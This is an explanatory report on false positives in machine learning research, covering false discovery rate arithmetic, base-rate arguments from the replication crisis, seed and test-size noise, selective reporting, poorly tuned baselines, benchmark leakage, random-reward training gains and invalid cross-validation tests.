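# False positives in machine learning research, and whether choosing hypotheses better reduces them

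## What a false positive is and what its frequency depends on

A false positive in research is a result that someone reports as support for a hypothesis that is false. Every experimental field produces some. Machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, is largely an experimental field. To test a new training method, for example, researchers train some models with it and compare their scores on a benchmark (a shared set of tasks with a scoring rule) with those of a baseline (the existing method). If the new method does better, they usually write a paper reporting the improvement. Some of these improvements shrink or vanish when other people test them again.

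The causes of false positives range from noise in one comparison to competition between laboratories. Researchers can reduce false positives by making tests harder for false hypotheses to pass, or by choosing hypotheses better so that they test fewer false ones. How much either approach helps can be worked out partly with simple arithmetic, but this requires defining "false" first, and machine learning papers make quite different kinds of claims.

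### What would make the claim false

Most often the claim is that one method beats another. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined claims like this in 347 medical imaging papers, and its definition of a false claim applies well beyond that field. When method A has scored higher than method B on a finite test set, the claim that A is better is false if A's true mean performance, meaning its average over an unlimited supply of test cases, is no higher than B's.

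A trained model's "true mean performance" depends partly on random choices made in training, such as the starting values of the network's weights. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so training A again with another seed gives a somewhat different model and score. A paper can therefore be wrong that its method is better than another even when its trained model did beat the other one. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds a term for variation between seeds to the calculation of Christodoulou and colleagues, and the probability of a false claim rises sharply.

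Other papers claim that a mechanism explains a behaviour, such as that a network uses certain internal components to judge the mood of a sentence. Such a claim is false if the network does not work that way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found "responses" to human emotions in a dead fish, applies an extreme check by running the analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In a randomised version of the language model BERT, tested on 300 sentences from film reviews, some internal components correlated with positive or negative sentiment at the usual 5% threshold. Those correlations arose by chance because many tests were run, and a standard correction would remove them. A probe (a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity) also predicted sentiment with some accuracy. This result is harder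 to dismiss because the information presumably is there, as a random network scrambles its input without erasing it. But the further claim that the network computes sentiment is false.

Mechanism claims have another difficulty, which the same paper presents as the deeper one. Networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the behaviour on their own, so a circuit that can produce it may not be the explanation for it.

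A paper can also claim that a system has some property, such as understanding text. The usual problem with these claims is construct validity, which is whether the measurement captures the concept. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "reading comprehension", a phrase that misleads when a model reaches its score without using the passage. The claim that the model comprehends the passage is then a false positive, even though the score is genuine and reproducible.

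In each case the verdict attaches to a sentence, and the same table of scores can support a true sentence or a false one. *Position* (2026), a paper about the phrase "state of the art", points out that the phrase implies more than the highest average score, and that many winners by average do not win consistently or by a meaningful margin. It recommends narrower wording such as "ranks first on this benchmark". A paper that adopts the narrower wording has turned some potential false positives into true statements without running a single new experiment. (Whether the true statement is still interesting is another matter.)

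### Failures that are something else

It is easy to lump several other problems together with false positives.

A result fails to reproduce when someone reruns the same code on the same data and gets different numbers. Hullman and colleagues attribute this to things like missing seeds, tuning parameters and computing infrastructure that outsiders do not have. An irreproducible number is bad evidence, but the hypothesis behind it may still be true. A false positive can also reproduce every time, as the reading comprehension case shows. Replication, which means testing the claim again with new runs, new data or a new implementation, is more likely to expose a false positive, though a replication that uses the same unsuitable measurement will repeat the mistake.

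Experiments can also overestimate a true effect. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, simulated 100,000 experiments with 16 observations in each of two groups and a true difference of exactly 1 standard deviation. About 78% of them reached statistical significance, and among those the average measured difference was 1.14 standard deviations. Experiments that happen to overestimate the effect are more likely to pass the significance threshold, so the significant results are inflated on average even when every experiment is run correctly. The inflation is worse when the experiments are small. If a paper's claim depends on the size of a gain, this inflation can make the claim false even though the gain is real.

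A true effect may also fail to generalise, so that the method helps on the benchmark in the paper but does nothing elsewhere. Hullman and colleagues say this is common when researchers compare models across benchmarks.

That last distinction can be hard to apply. In one hypothetical case, a team tries a new training method on models of five sizes and finds a gain only in the model with a billion parameters. Is this gain a false positive?

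The gain at a billion parameters might be pure noise. If the method does nothing at any model size and the team tests each size separately at the 5% level, the chance that at least one size shows a "gain" is about 23% (own calculation, assuming independent tests). The team could check this by training more models at a billion parameters with fresh seeds. If the gain disappears, the original result was a false positive, regardless of how the team worded it.

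Suppose that the gain stays. Then "the method helps at a billion parameters" is true, but "the method helps at every size" is false. A paper that makes the second claim on this evidence contains a false positive, even though the effect at a billion parameters is real. "The method helps on average across these five sizes" could be true or false. If the paper says only that the method "improves language models", without saying which ones, we can't use the definition to decide whether the claim is a false positive. Hullman and colleagues describe such claims as irrefutable because readers take them to apply beyond the models and data in the paper, but the authors specify too little for any further experiment to count against them. The definition therefore works in this hard case only if the claim has a stated scope, and many claims in the field don't have one.

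### How many positives are false

Now the arithmetic. Three quantities go in:

- the base rate $b$, the share of hypotheses that are true before anyone tests them
- the power $w$, the probability that a test detects a true hypothesis
- the false-positive rate $\alpha$, the share of false hypotheses that pass the test anyway

What comes out is the false discovery rate, the share of positive results that are false:

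$$\text{FDR} = \frac{(1-b)\,\alpha}{(1-b)\,\alpha + b\,w}$$

Colquhoun calculates the false discovery rate for 1,000 hypotheses with a base rate of 10%, power of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Of these, 80 of the 100 true hypotheses and 45 of the 900 false ones test positive. So 45 of the 125 positive results are false, which is a false discovery rate of 36%.

The false-positive rate is the probability of a positive result given that the hypothesis is false, while the false discovery rate is the probability that the hypothesis is false given a positive result. People tend to assume that a 5% false-positive rate means a 5% false discovery rate. Smaldino, in *Five Models of Science, Illustrating How Selection Shapes Methods*, reports that when researchers gave a version of this problem to students with scientific training, the most common answer was that a positive result from a test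 with a 5% false-positive rate is 95% likely to be right. Colquhoun (2015), in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, conceded that the term "false discovery rate" may have been a mistake, since statisticians also use it in the quite different context of correcting for many tests run at once.

The formula is easier to reason with as odds. The number of false positives for each true positive is

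$$\frac{1-b}{b} \times \frac{\alpha}{w}$$

The left factor depends only on the hypotheses and the right one only on the test. In Colquhoun's example they are 9 and 1/16. Making either factor four times as large does exactly the same damage to the false discovery rate, and there is more than one way to do it:

| Situation (1,000 hypotheses) | Base rate | False-positive rate | Power | True positives | False positives | Share false |
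|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colquhoun's example | 10% | 5% | 80% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| Lax test | 10% | 20% | 80% | 80 | 180 | 69% |
| Insensitive test | 10% | 5% | 20% | 20 | 45 | 69% |
| Few true hypotheses | 2.7% | 5% | 80% | 22 | 49 | 69% |
| Many true hypotheses | 50% | 5% | 80% | 400 | 25 | 6% |

(The three rows at 69% were calculated for this report.) A field in which 69% of the positives are false may have lax tests, tests too small to detect much, or careful tests of mostly false hypotheses, and the percentage alone does not show which. The other columns help to some extent, because lax tests yield 260 positives per thousand hypotheses, while a shortage of true hypotheses yields about 70. But using that difference requires knowing how many tests came out negative, which readers of published papers generally do not know.

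Bias can raise the false-positive rate above the nominal $\alpha$ of 5%. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005), which made this kind of calculation famous, includes a term $u$ for bias, the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive through flexible analysis or selective reporting. With $u$ at 10%, the effective false-positive rate is 14.5%, although researchers would still report 5%. Colquhoun's 36% then becomes 61% (own calculation from Ioannidis's formula).

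The least certain number here is the base rate, the share of tested hypotheses that are true. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, called Colquhoun's 10% "wholly unrealistic", but admitted that they had no more idea of the true value than he did. The base rate matters a great deal. If half the hypotheses are true, a conventional test performs roughly as people expect, as the bottom row of the table shows.

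### Bird's argument

Attempts to repeat published experiments in psychology and medicine have often failed. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to confirm 53 prominent cancer studies and succeeded with six. The usual explanation is bad research practice. Bird (2021), in *Understanding the Replication Crisis as a Base Rate Fallacy*, argues instead that even good science will produce many such failures in a field where most hypotheses are false.

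Bird imagines a Professor S, who works in a new area with little theory to guide her. One in ten of her hypotheses is true. Her tests have a false-positive rate of 5% and power of 95%, which is better than in most real studies. Even so, about a third of her positive results are false, and she looks careless when colleagues retest them. Even with a power of 100%, which is impossible, 31% of her positives would still be false. To bring the share down to 5%, she would have to cut her false-positive rate to about 0.56%, one-ninth of the conventional level. Bird says that people who find the failed retests shocking are neglecting the base rate, like a doctor who assumes that a patient who tests positive for a rare disease on a 95% accurate test has a 95% chance of having it.

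An old objection to calculations like this is that two quantities in the real world are never exactly equal, so the "no difference" hypothesis is always false and nobody can reject it wrongly. Bird answers that hypotheses about causes are different, because a drug very often has no effect at all on the condition it is supposed to treat. This answer works less well for machine learning, since two training methods probably never perform *exactly* alike. Christodoulou and colleagues avoid the problem by using a definition that depends only on whether A is truly better than B.

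Bird explains why the base rate might be low by contrasting psychology with particle physics. The Higgs boson was predicted by a theory with enormous experimental support, and most physicists expected to find it. Hypotheses in social psychology come largely from intuition or from analogy with earlier findings, and when those findings are false positives, the new hypotheses are more likely to be false too. Bird sees three possible responses: accept the low base rate and trust single results less, find better hypotheses, or demand stricter tests. Stricter tests would also encourage better hypotheses, because they need larger samples and so allow fewer studies, which Bird expects scientists to reserve for the hypotheses most likely to be true.

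In *Misunderstanding the replication crisis*, a short blog post based on the abstract, Twardy (2023) replies that this "merely states the problem". Ioannidis had already said that most findings would be false if most hypotheses were. This is fair as far as the mathematics goes, and *Should We Strive to Make Science Bias-Free?* lists several others with similar diagnoses. But the argument goes beyond stating the problem, because if careful laboratories can produce a high rate of failed replications, the failures alone are poor evidence that any particular scientist was careless.

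Bird does not establish that the base rate is low enough. He acknowledges that inferring a low base rate from failed replications would assume the explanation in dispute. He cites one analysis that puts the base rate in psychology at about 10%, but otherwise relies on the general considerations about theory. Autzen (2022) challenges him on this point in *Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?*. Medical hypotheses vary widely in how likely they are to be true. Using Ioannidis's own guesses for the base rates, a positive result is true 94% of the time if it comes from an adequately powered randomised trial with even prior odds, but 0.4% of the time if it comes from an underpowered search through a thousand candidates. An average across such different cases explains nothing until we know how many of each there are.

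Autzen also complains that Bird's model leaves out selective reporting. He cites a comparison, by Kaplan and Irvin, of large heart-disease trials before and after 2000, when researchers began to register their plans in advance. Of 30 earlier trials, 57% found a benefit, compared with 8% of 25 later ones. Registering a plan doesn't make a hypothesis more likely to be true. As a rough calculation, if power was 80% and the false-positive rate 5% throughout, the base rate of true hypotheses must have fallen from 69% to 4%. If instead the base rate was 4% all along, with the same power, the earlier trials must have had an effective false-positive rate of around 56% (own calculations). The second explanation seems much more believable, though the truth could lie between them, 8% of 25 trials is only two trials, and other things about heart medicine also changed around 2000. Still, the dispute needs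 this sort of evidence, from a change that should affect the tests but not the hypotheses.

### What carries over from psychology

Hullman and colleagues compare errors in social psychology research with those in machine learning research, mainly research that trains classifiers. Many of the errors are similar. In both fields, researchers make choices about data after seeing how those choices affect the results, run comparisons too small to detect the differences they care about, and describe their findings in much broader terms than their experiments support. Psychologists, often without noticing, make choices that favor statistically significant results, while machine learning researchers make choices that favor beating the best existing score. These practices raise the effective false-positive rate in the same way as Ioannidis's $u$.

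Psychology has a nominal false-positive rate of 5% because researchers there conventionally run a significance test, but many machine learning papers report no such test. In the sample of Christodoulou and colleagues, more than 80% of the papers printed the winning score in bold, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers (segmentation means outlining structures in an image) tested whether the difference was significant. If the higher score always wins, a new method that is exactly as good as the baseline wins about half the time. With a false-positive rate of 50% in the 1,000-hypothesis example, and perfect power, there would be 450 false positives and 100 true ones, so 82% of the positives would be false (own calculation). This is a pessimistic case, since many useless methods are clearly worse than the baseline and would lose. Still, Bird's explanation,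 that the tests are sound and the hypotheses are the problem, cannot simply be applied to a field where many papers report no test.

The two fields also have different kinds of errors. A typical psychology experiment has few participants and noisy measurements, so more participants would help. Critics of machine learning worry more about systematic errors, such as test data that leak into training, measurements that don't capture the intended concept, and poorly tuned baselines. Hullman and colleagues cite work in which enough tuning mostly removed the claimed differences between generative adversarial networks, a family of models that generate images. A larger test set would not have exposed that problem, because it would only have made the estimate from an unfair comparison more precise.

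A machine learning experiment is a program, so rerunning it should be easier than repeating a study that requires recruiting another few hundred people, if the code and data are public and the run is affordable. Hullman and colleagues note that many researchers cannot even attempt this for large models.

Bird judged a field's base rate by whether the field has a well-supported theory from which its hypotheses follow. Hullman and colleagues observe that machine learning has no foundational statistical theory that explains why deep networks perform as they do. By Bird's criterion, then, it looks more like social psychology than particle physics. But the criterion can only suggest whether the base rate is higher or lower, not by how much, and a researcher without a theory may still be good at guessing which ideas will work.

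## How a single comparison produces a false result

A comparison of two methods usually produces one score for each. For example, a paper might report that method A is better than baseline B because A scored 34 on a benchmark and B scored 31. If A is in fact no better than B, there are six common explanations for its higher score.

| What went wrong | How A got ahead | Do more runs on the same test help? |
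|---|---|---|
| Seed variation | A had a lucky training run or happened to give lucky answers | Yes |
| Too few test items | The problems happened to suit A | No, only more problems help |
| Selective reporting | The team tried several versions of A and reported the best | Only if the runs are new and use the chosen version |
| Unequal tuning | The team adjusted A's settings more carefully than B's | No |
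| Leakage | Test problems or their answers got into A's training | No, only unseen problems help |
| Invalid significance test | The formula understates the noise, so a chance lead passes as significant | No, and they can make it worse |

Seed variation and small tests produce random errors, which hurt A as often as they help it. With selective reporting, researchers publish the results that favour A and leave out the rest. Unequal tuning and leakage favour A every time someone repeats the experiment, so the false result replicates until someone tunes the baseline properly or changes the test.

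### Seeds and small tests

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one run and miss it on the next. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much this affects scores. They ran nine small open models that write out their reasoning before answering, 20 times each, on several mathematics tests. One test, AIME'24, has 30 problems from an American school competition, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

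They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs that differ only in the seed. The upper figure probably describes the gap between the best and worst runs, since 30 independently answered problems can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points, and most of the AIME'24 values in their own results table lie between 2 and 8. That is still a lot when papers compete over gains of a few points. (The worry is old by the standards of the field. Henderson and colleagues warned in 2018 that results in deep reinforcement learning were hard to reproduce.)

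The number of problems causes a separate error. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a randomly chosen problem, its score on $n$ problems has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With an accuracy of $p$ = 50% on $n$ = 30 problems, the standard error is 9.1 points. The scores of two such models tested on separate sets of 30 problems would have to differ by about 25 points to be significant at the 5% level. A 3-point difference would be significant only with about 2,100 problems in each set (own calculations).

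Running the model many times solves only part of this problem. One of the nine models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The formula gives a larger figure, 8.3 points, for a model at that level because it also includes the chance variation from which 30 problems the examiners set. Rerunning the model on the same 30 problems can't measure that variation. Subtracting one variance from the other leaves a standard deviation of about 6.7 points for the choice of problems (own calculation). Averaging ten runs reduces the 4.8 points to 1.5 but doesn't change the 6.7.

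Testing both models on the same problems helps, because a hard problem tends to be hard for both. Suppose the two models get different results on six of the 30 problems. If they are equally good, each model has a 50% chance of winning each of those six. For its lead to be significant, A has to win all six (p = 0.03), since winning five gives p = 0.22. So even with this design, A needs a lead of 20 percentage points (own calculation).

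Hardware and software add variation that a seed does not control. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters, and the average scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Some of that difference is chance, since five averages of ten runs each would typically spread over about 4 points even if the clusters were identical (own calculation).

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested a batch of published models under uniform conditions. Several of these started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and added reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training algorithm strengthens whatever earned a reward. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and similar tests for their models. In the retest, the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 on AIME'24, against 28.7 for the model they started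 from, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Of the models built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across tests, reaching 37.0 on AIME'24. Ten runs per model were enough to show this. With one run each, a method with no effect would show a gain that large about one time in nine (own calculation).

STILL-3, one of the models listed as a failure, is less clear-cut. Its average of 34.7 on AIME'24 is 2.6 standard errors above the starting model's (own calculation), which would normally count as significant, but it gained at most 2 points on the other five tests. The AIME'24 gain could be a small real effect. It could also be a false positive, because with about ten models and six tests each, a few results like this should turn up by chance.

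### Reporting the best of several

Twenty independent tests of false hypotheses at the 5% level produce at least one false positive 64% of the time, because $1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$ (own calculation). A standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers the 64% to about 5%. But the correction requires the number of tests, and a paper that reports only one of twenty variants doesn't include it.

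The same thing happens without a significance test. If a team runs one method ten times and reports the best run, that run scores on average 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B has a standard deviation of 4.8 points on AIME'24, so its best of ten runs would score about 36 (own calculations). That is nearly as high as the 37 scored by DeepScaleR, which is actually a better model.

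Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, tested this kind of selection on real training runs. Differentially private training adds random noise so that the finished model reveals very little about any one person's data, and this noise makes results vary more from run to run. They fine-tuned an image classifier 500 times with different seeds at each of four noise levels, and another 500 times without privacy noise. To simulate a dishonest researcher, they drew 10 of the 500 runs, called the best three "the proposed method", and drew three more at random as "the baseline". Both groups came from the same method, so any win for "the proposed method" was false. They repeated this 1,000 times per setting.

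The "proposed method" came out significantly better on a paired t-test at the 5% level in 141 to 191 of the 1,000 repeats. Bao and Bindschaedler expected about 50 significant results without seed selection, though only about half of those would have favoured the proposed method, because the test is two-sided. They call the share of false results a false discovery rate, but in this report's terms it is a false-positive rate, because none of the hypotheses tested were true.

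They also tried a rule of thumb common in machine learning papers, which counts a method as better if its mean minus one standard deviation is above the baseline's mean plus one standard deviation. This rule produced a false win 345 to 402 times. It fails so often because picking the top three runs raises the mean and shrinks the standard deviation. The gap between the best and worst of the top three is about half what three random runs would show (own calculation), so the higher score also looks reliable.

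Most selection is less cynical than this. A team usually tries ten versions of a method, with different designs or settings, and some really are better than others. Picking the best is sensible, but its score is still too high. If the real differences between versions are about as large as the differences caused by noise, then on average half of the winner's lead over the group disappears on a retest (own calculation). It is therefore a mistake to report the score that won the selection. New runs of the winner, ideally on problems not used to choose it, give a fair estimate.

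*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 ways to inflate a result short of fraud. Researchers can report only the best of many random seeds ("golden seed"), drop parts of a benchmark until their method wins ("subset hacking"), or choose an evaluation program after seeing the scores ("harness hacking"). In one case the paper cites, the language model Llama-65b scored about 30% lower on a popular knowledge test under one evaluation program than under others, because of tiny differences in how the programs formatted the prompt.

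Leech and colleagues group most of these practices under contamination, cherry-picking and misreporting, and mark which ones could plausibly happen by accident. In their judgement, a researcher could under-tune a baseline by accident but could not choose a golden seed that way. They say they are giving examples and have not measured how common the practices are, so the field's false-positive rate can't be inferred from the length of the list. They also include the failure to publish negative results, which distorts a literature even when each paper in it is sound.

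### A baseline that had less help

Researchers have to choose settings for almost every training method, and they spend more time on the settings of the new method than on those of the old one. The resulting advantage can be as large as the claimed improvement. Leech and colleagues cite a review of papers claiming that machine learning beats conventional solvers for a class of physics equations. The review found that 79% of these papers had compared against a weak baseline.

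*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined claims about optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. The standard optimizer for language models is AdamW. Researchers had proposed many replacements that reportedly reached the same quality faster, with most claimed speedups between 1.4 and 2 times. Several of their papers took the AdamW settings from the recipe published for GPT-3 in 2020. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, which sets the size of each adjustment, and AdamW itself became up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A rival that was twice as fast as AdamW under the old recipe might therefore have had no advantage over tuned AdamW.

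They then compared AdamW with ten rivals. They tuned each optimizer separately, varying one setting at a time and keeping any change that helped, until nothing did. They did this for models of up to about half a billion parameters and for several amounts of training data. After this tuning, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters the best rivals were about 1.1 times as fast, and their models did no better on ordinary benchmarks. The earlier claim closest to the measured value was for an optimizer called Soap, and it came from one of the few papers in which the baseline was tuned separately.

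Giving both methods the same settings would not have been fair either. Lion, one of the rivals, works best with a weight decay setting of about 0.6, while AdamW works best at about 0.1, so any shared value would put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

The claim that the advantage fades with model size is less well supported than the claim that earlier speed-ups were exaggerated. Full tuning at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so Wen and colleagues extrapolated the best settings from smaller models. They checked the extrapolation with a full search only for AdamW. If it was slightly off for the rival optimizers, the comparison at that size unfairly favored AdamW, whereas unfair comparisons usually favor the new optimizer. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that two published rules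 for setting the learning rate of Muon, one of the strongest rivals, failed to find the best value as models got wider. Wen and colleagues did not use those rules, so this shows only that the error is easy to make.

A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), again found a speed-up of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but 20 to 30% for a modified version. It also reported a gain at 8 billion parameters, although the researchers chose the settings for both of those runs by hand. Muon therefore looks faster than AdamW at the sizes tested, but the claim that it was twice as fast came mostly from comparing it with a badly tuned AdamW.

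A baseline can also lose only because it was tested carelessly. In a 2025 online analysis, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers that claimed to improve language models' reasoning through reinforcement learning. They compared the scores the papers reported for the models before training with scores from the official releases or from retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the seven papers, the reported starting scores were much too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the starting model's correct score. Much of the reported improvement could therefore have come from learning to put answers in the expected format, or from fixing other problems that a better prompt or longer output limit would fix without training.

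One of the seven trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and reported a starting score of about 49% on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model. If the higher figure is right, the gain from training falls from 21 points to about 6 (own calculation).

That subtraction isn't quite a fair comparison, though, because it uses a starting score from one evaluation setup and a final score from another, and the better setup might have raised the final score as well. Settling the matter requires testing both models in the same way, but the trained models had not been released. The analysis therefore shows that these papers gave too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims are false.

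### Leakage, and gains from random rewards

Leakage means that information about the test reaches the model before the test. It differs from unequal tuning because the score itself is wrong as a measure of ability, even with no comparison in sight. Language models learn from text collected across the web, where many benchmark problems and their solutions also appear. Older image benchmarks have the problem too. Leech and colleagues report that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, have near-duplicates in the training images, and 10% in its sister set CIFAR-100. (A whole field can also leak a test slowly, by designing methods around it for years.)

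If both methods benefit equally from the leak, the comparison between them may still be valid. It becomes unreliable when the new method is better at drawing out what the model has memorised. This may have happened in the paper that the 49% above comes from, which reported one of the stranger results of 2025.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers and by 21.4 points when they gave rewards at random. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they cannot have taught the model any. They often had no effect on models from other families, such as Meta's Llama3.

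Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO, the training algorithm. GRPO limits how far a single update can move the model, and they show that this limit favours behaviour that was already likely, whatever the reward. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in computer code without running it, which helps it. Under spurious rewards, the share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a toy problem with two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards the action the model was already more likely to choose, while an older standard algorithm did not.

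*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the result to leakage instead. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. On newly generated arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have seen, training with correct rewards gave steady improvement, while training with random rewards was unstable. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen2.5-Math's technical report acknowledges possible contamination from the dataset behind MATH-500.

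The dispute was still open in October 2026. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that a third group found the bias in GRPO too small to explain the gains and also saw gains on models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) finds that random rewards have effects in several model families, and treats these effects as a measure of what a model can already do. The review notes that the studies used different prompts and training details, and that the gains largely vanished on AIME'25, an exam newer than the model.

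Hochlehnert and colleagues found a similar pattern when they retested models trained with ordinary rewards. Two methods, Oat-Zero and LIMR, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's AIME'24 score from 20.7 to 28.0 and 30.7, respectively. On AIME'25, the starting model scored 8.7 and the trained ones 8.8 and 7.8. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting. Leaked problems would produce the same pattern, and so would keeping whichever version did best on AIME'24. AIME'25 was also harder, which leaves less room for differences to show.

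Random rewards raised this model's score on this test by 21 points, and it hardly matters for comparing methods which explanation of that gain is right. If a new reward raises the score by 20 points under the same conditions, that result alone doesn't show that the new reward is better than a random one.

### Significance tests that assume too much

Even when the scores are fair, a significance test can be wrong about how surprising one method's lead over another is. The most common case comes from cross-validation, a way of reusing scarce data. Researchers split the data into, say, ten parts, or "folds", train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each fold has served as the test set. This gives ten scores for each method, and so ten differences between the two methods, which many people then put into an ordinary t-test.

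A t-test assumes that the ten differences are independent, but they aren't, because any two training sets share most of their data. If the training data happen to suit method A, they suit it in all ten rounds. The ten differences then vary less than the results of ten separate experiments would, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

If $\rho$ is the correlation between folds and $K$ their number, the true variance of the average difference exceeds the variance that the t-test estimates by a factor of

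$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\rho}{1-\rho}$$

With ten folds and a correlation of only 0.13, the factor is about 2.5, which raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 19% (own calculation, assuming normally distributed differences).

*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figure as the average for such tests in simulations with ten-fold cross-validation. Its 420 simulated scenarios covered image recognition, brain imaging, ecology and systems biology. Many researchers repeat the whole cross-validation with new splits to get steadier results, but this makes the test worse. Each repeat adds ten more numbers, which the t-test treats as new evidence although they come from the same data. With enough repeats, the false-positive rate approaches 100%.

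Zeng and colleagues also checked how often published research wrongly treats fold-level scores as independent. They searched biomedical journals with high impact factors for studies from June 2020 to June 2025 that used cross-validation to compare models, and found 1,875. More than half, 1,008, did not clearly report any test or confidence interval. Only 210 described a test on fold-level scores well enough to be checked, and 204 of those (97%) used one that wrongly assumes independence. That percentage therefore covers only studies that reported their statistics relatively well. The work is a preprint, and Zeng and colleagues admit making the same mistake in their earlier papers.

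### How large an effect has to be

Large effects survive chance errors. If a new method doubles the score, nobody needs ten seeds and a corrected t-test to rule out chance. For this kind of error, we can also say how large an effect has to be.

Bao and Bindschaedler's rule of thumb is that each method needs about $16/d^2$ runs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, where $d$ is the true difference divided by the standard deviation between runs. With $n$ runs per method, the true difference therefore has to be at least about $4/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations to have that chance of being detected. The last column converts this threshold to points on AIME'24, using the standard deviation of 4.8 points measured for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (own calculations).

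| Runs per method | Difference needed, in standard deviations | Difference needed on AIME'24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (spread known from elsewhere) | 4 | 19 points |
| 3 | 2.3 | 11 points |
| 10 | 1.3 | 6 points |
| 64 | 0.5 | 2.4 points |

The table understates the difference required with three runs, because a paired t-test must estimate the noise from only three differences. A more exact calculation gives about 4.6 standard deviations, or 22 points (own calculation, assuming that pairing the runs removes no noise). If the reported run is the best of ten, the required difference rises by another 1.5 standard deviations.

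These figures cover only the variation caused by the random seed. The choice of test problems adds variation that has to be accounted for separately, though it shrinks quickly as the test gets longer. If two models disagree on a fifth of the problems, a 500-problem test can reliably detect a lead of about 6 points (own calculation).

Some published effects are far above these thresholds. Bao and Bindschaedler tested a method that trains on several altered copies of each image, and it raised accuracy from 71.7% to 77.8%. The standard deviation was 0.5 points, so the gain was about 12 standard deviations. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested OpenThinker-7B, which learned from the written-out reasoning of a stronger model. It scored 30.5 on AIME'24 and 26.0 on AIME'25, compared with 12.3 and 7.3 for the standard Qwen model of the same size.

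A large effect size offers much less protection against unequal tuning and leakage. A poorly chosen learning rate accounted for a twofold speed-up, and random rewards produced a gain of 21 points on 500 problems. No effect size is large enough to rule out these errors in general, because the error can be as large as the worst baseline or the worst leak allows. Researchers can measure the error directly by giving the baseline the same tuning effort or by running a dummy version of the method. In the experiment of Shao and colleagues, random rewards are such a dummy, and correct rewards beat them by 7.7 points (own calculation). That is a better estimate of what the correct rewards contributed on that test than their total gain of 29.1 points.

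Bao and Bindschaedler reproduced the reported results of all 11 methods they examined, but only seven fully kept their advantage on new datasets or with new models. One of the other four was a new way of limiting the influence of each training example. In one of their comparisons, it scored 95.05%, while the old way, which served as the baseline, scored 97.34%. The baseline's score was a new record for that task. Bao and Bindschaedler had reached it by accident with a powerful model and some adjusted settings, and they declined to call it an improvement.

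## How pressure on shared benchmarks distorts results

A careful team can avoid the errors in a single comparison, but a shared benchmark adds errors that no team can see from its own work. Suppose 100 teams each try a different idea for improving an image classifier, and none of the ideas has any effect. Each team trains one model, tests it once on the same 10,000 images and reports the score honestly. If every model's true accuracy is 90% and their mistakes are independent, the best of the 100 scores will be about three quarters of a percentage point too high (own calculation). That model goes to the top of the leaderboard, and other teams start building on its method.

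Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on machine learning from psychology’s reproducibility crisis*, describe a single researcher doing the same thing by publishing only the most promising of many ideas. They count this as a form of hypothesising after the results are known. In the example, this selection happens across the field as a whole rather than within any of the 100 teams.

Competition on a common test can mislead a field in four ways:

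- Researchers keep the methods that did well on one set of test items, and some of those methods suit only those items (overfitting through reuse).
- Test items or their answers get into the training data (contamination).
- The score is accurate but measures something other than what people claim it measures (poor validity).
- A developer tests many models and lets the public see only the best score (selective submission).

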